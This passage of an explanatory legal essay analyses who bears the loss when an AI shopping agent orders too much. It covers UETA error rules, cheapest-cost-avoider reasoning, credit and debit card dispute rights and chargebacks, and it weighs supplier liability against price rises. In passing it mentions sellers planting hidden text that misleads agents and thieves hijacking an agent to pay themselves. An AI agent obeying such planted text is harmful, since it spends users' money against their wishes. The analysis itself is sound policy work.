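This protection made sense around 2000, when the seller nearly always ran the program and could add a confirmation page. A buyer who uses an agent may lose it even if the seller does everything right, because the agent can click through the page in a fraction of a second.

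UETA's rule on agreed error checks could narrow the gap, because the comments apply it to machine errors as well as human ones. For example, the marketplace and its customers might agree that agents will send a spending limit and that the seller's system will check each order against it. If the agent sends a $500 limit and the seller skips the check, the buyer could probably avoid the $3,800 order even though her own agent caused the error. The rule would not help her if she had set the limit at $5,000. The marketplace could also exclude the rule in its terms.

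### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

UETA's drafters justified that rule by placing the loss on "the party in the best position to have avoided the change or error". Economists and lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Making that party pay is meant to encourage it to take precautions, so that fewer losses occur.

The easiest way to prevent a slip on the seller's site is for the seller to show a confirmation page. The easiest way to prevent errors caused by hidden text is for the seller not to plant any. If the agent misreads its instruction, the seller can do little unless the agent sends a limit. The supplier can improve the agent, or make it show the user any unusually large order before paying. The user can also set a limit, if the product offers one.

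If the user types the wrong number to her agent, she and the supplier share responsibility more evenly. She could have reread her message, and the supplier could have shown her the total. Once she has seen "100 seats, $3,800" and pressed "buy", she is in the best position to stop the order.

The supplier can often prevent such errors at the lowest cost, but it is not a party to the sale and its terms usually disclaim responsibility. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a total disclaimer unconscionable. Few people would sue over $3,420 to test that, particularly if the terms require arbitration. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to settle liability in their contracts with agent suppliers, which is good advice for those large enough to negotiate.

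### Disputing the charge

Under American payment law, the woman can also seek a refund through her card issuer, which may reverse the charge without first deciding who is right under contract law. What she can claim depends on how she paid.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If a cardholder gave an AI agent her card details so that it could buy things, the issuer will probably argue that the agent had authority. If the agent is only a tool, as the appeals court held in Amazon's case against Perplexity, then no other person used the card. That ruling could therefore deprive customers of this protection.

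The problem is similar for debit cards under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments. If a consumer hands over the means of access to her account, the transfers that follow generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. Telling the bank would protect her from the agent's later orders but not from the mistaken one it has already placed. Her claim would be stronger if a thief had hijacked the agent to send himself money, since she never gave the thief access.

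A credit card also gives her the right to dispute a billing error, including a charge for something she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which it must finish within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. She could say she never accepted the 90 extra seats, but the seller would reply that it delivered what the order asked for. Whether she accepted them depends on state contract law. Her case is strong if she made a typing error on the seller's site and cancelled the order, and much weaker if her own agent misread her instructions.

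Another federal rule lets her raise against the card issuer the defences she has against the seller, but only for the part of the price she has not yet paid. The purchase must also have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and it is often unclear where an online purchase happens.

Card networks set their own rules for chargebacks, which return money from a seller's bank to a buyer's. These rules are contracts between banks rather than consumer rights, and they can cover debit and business cards too. Typical grounds for a chargeback are fraud, non-delivery and a promised refund that the seller did not pay. Ordering too many items is not normally grounds for one. The seller can contest a chargeback with its records, and the agent's log may help it. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends logs partly because they can show that a user authorised her agent. The log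 would help the user instead if it showed that she typed 10.

Even a successful dispute does not cancel the contract. The seller could still sue for $3,420 or close her account, though a lawsuit would often cost more than it recovered.

The practice in Singapore has far less protection. The American rules on billing errors and debit transfers cover only consumers. The $50 limit also covers business credit cards, but a Singapore bank probably issued the practice's card, so local law and the card network's rules would apply. If the practice paid by bank transfer, it would usually have to ask the seller for its money back.

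Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that existing rules on payments and unauthorised transactions "do not map neatly onto autonomous conduct". Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Treasury Secretary to encourage rules on AI agents in financial services (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). His bill also directs the FTC to write its regulations with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E. The two agencies could use those regulations to settle what counts as an authorised payment, but the bill does not require them to.

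### Would refunds raise prices or make buyers careless?

Sellers and suppliers could object that if they had to bear these losses, they would raise their prices and buyers would stop checking their orders. They would be partly right about prices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one agent order in 2,000 causes a $3,420 loss, an average of $1.71 per order. If suppliers paid for these losses, they would probably raise their charges by about that much.

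But buyers already bear that $1.71 on average. One in 2,000 loses $3,420, instead of the loss being spread across everyone. Making the supplier bear the loss also gives it a reason to prevent errors. If a prompt on orders above $500 stopped nine errors in ten, the average would fall to about 17 cents. For software, though not for perishable goods like cut flowers, the true cost is lower still, because unused seats cost a seller very little to take back.

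Making sellers pay for an error is harder to justify when they could not have noticed it. Sellers would spread the cost over all their customers, including people who have never used an AI agent. The objection that liability raises prices is therefore much stronger against a general duty on sellers than against one on suppliers.

A buyer who could always get her money back after a typing error would have less reason to read the confirmation prompt. The risk of carelessness is smaller when the agent misreads her, since checking her own message would not have revealed the error. UETA lets a buyer cancel an order she mistyped if she gives prompt notice and returns the goods unused, and the same conditions could apply to agents' mistakes.

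Credit cards also offer some evidence. The $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges dates from 1970, and cards still became an everyday way to pay. The limit also gave issuers a strong reason to build systems that detect suspicious charges. The comparison is imperfect, because a cardholder has less control over a thief than a customer has over her own AI agent.

The objection is most convincing for small suppliers. A volunteer who gives away a shopping agent could not refund $3,420, and might withdraw it or make it ask for approval before every purchase. Approving one large order takes little effort, but a user who must approve every box of printer paper may as well do the shopping herself.
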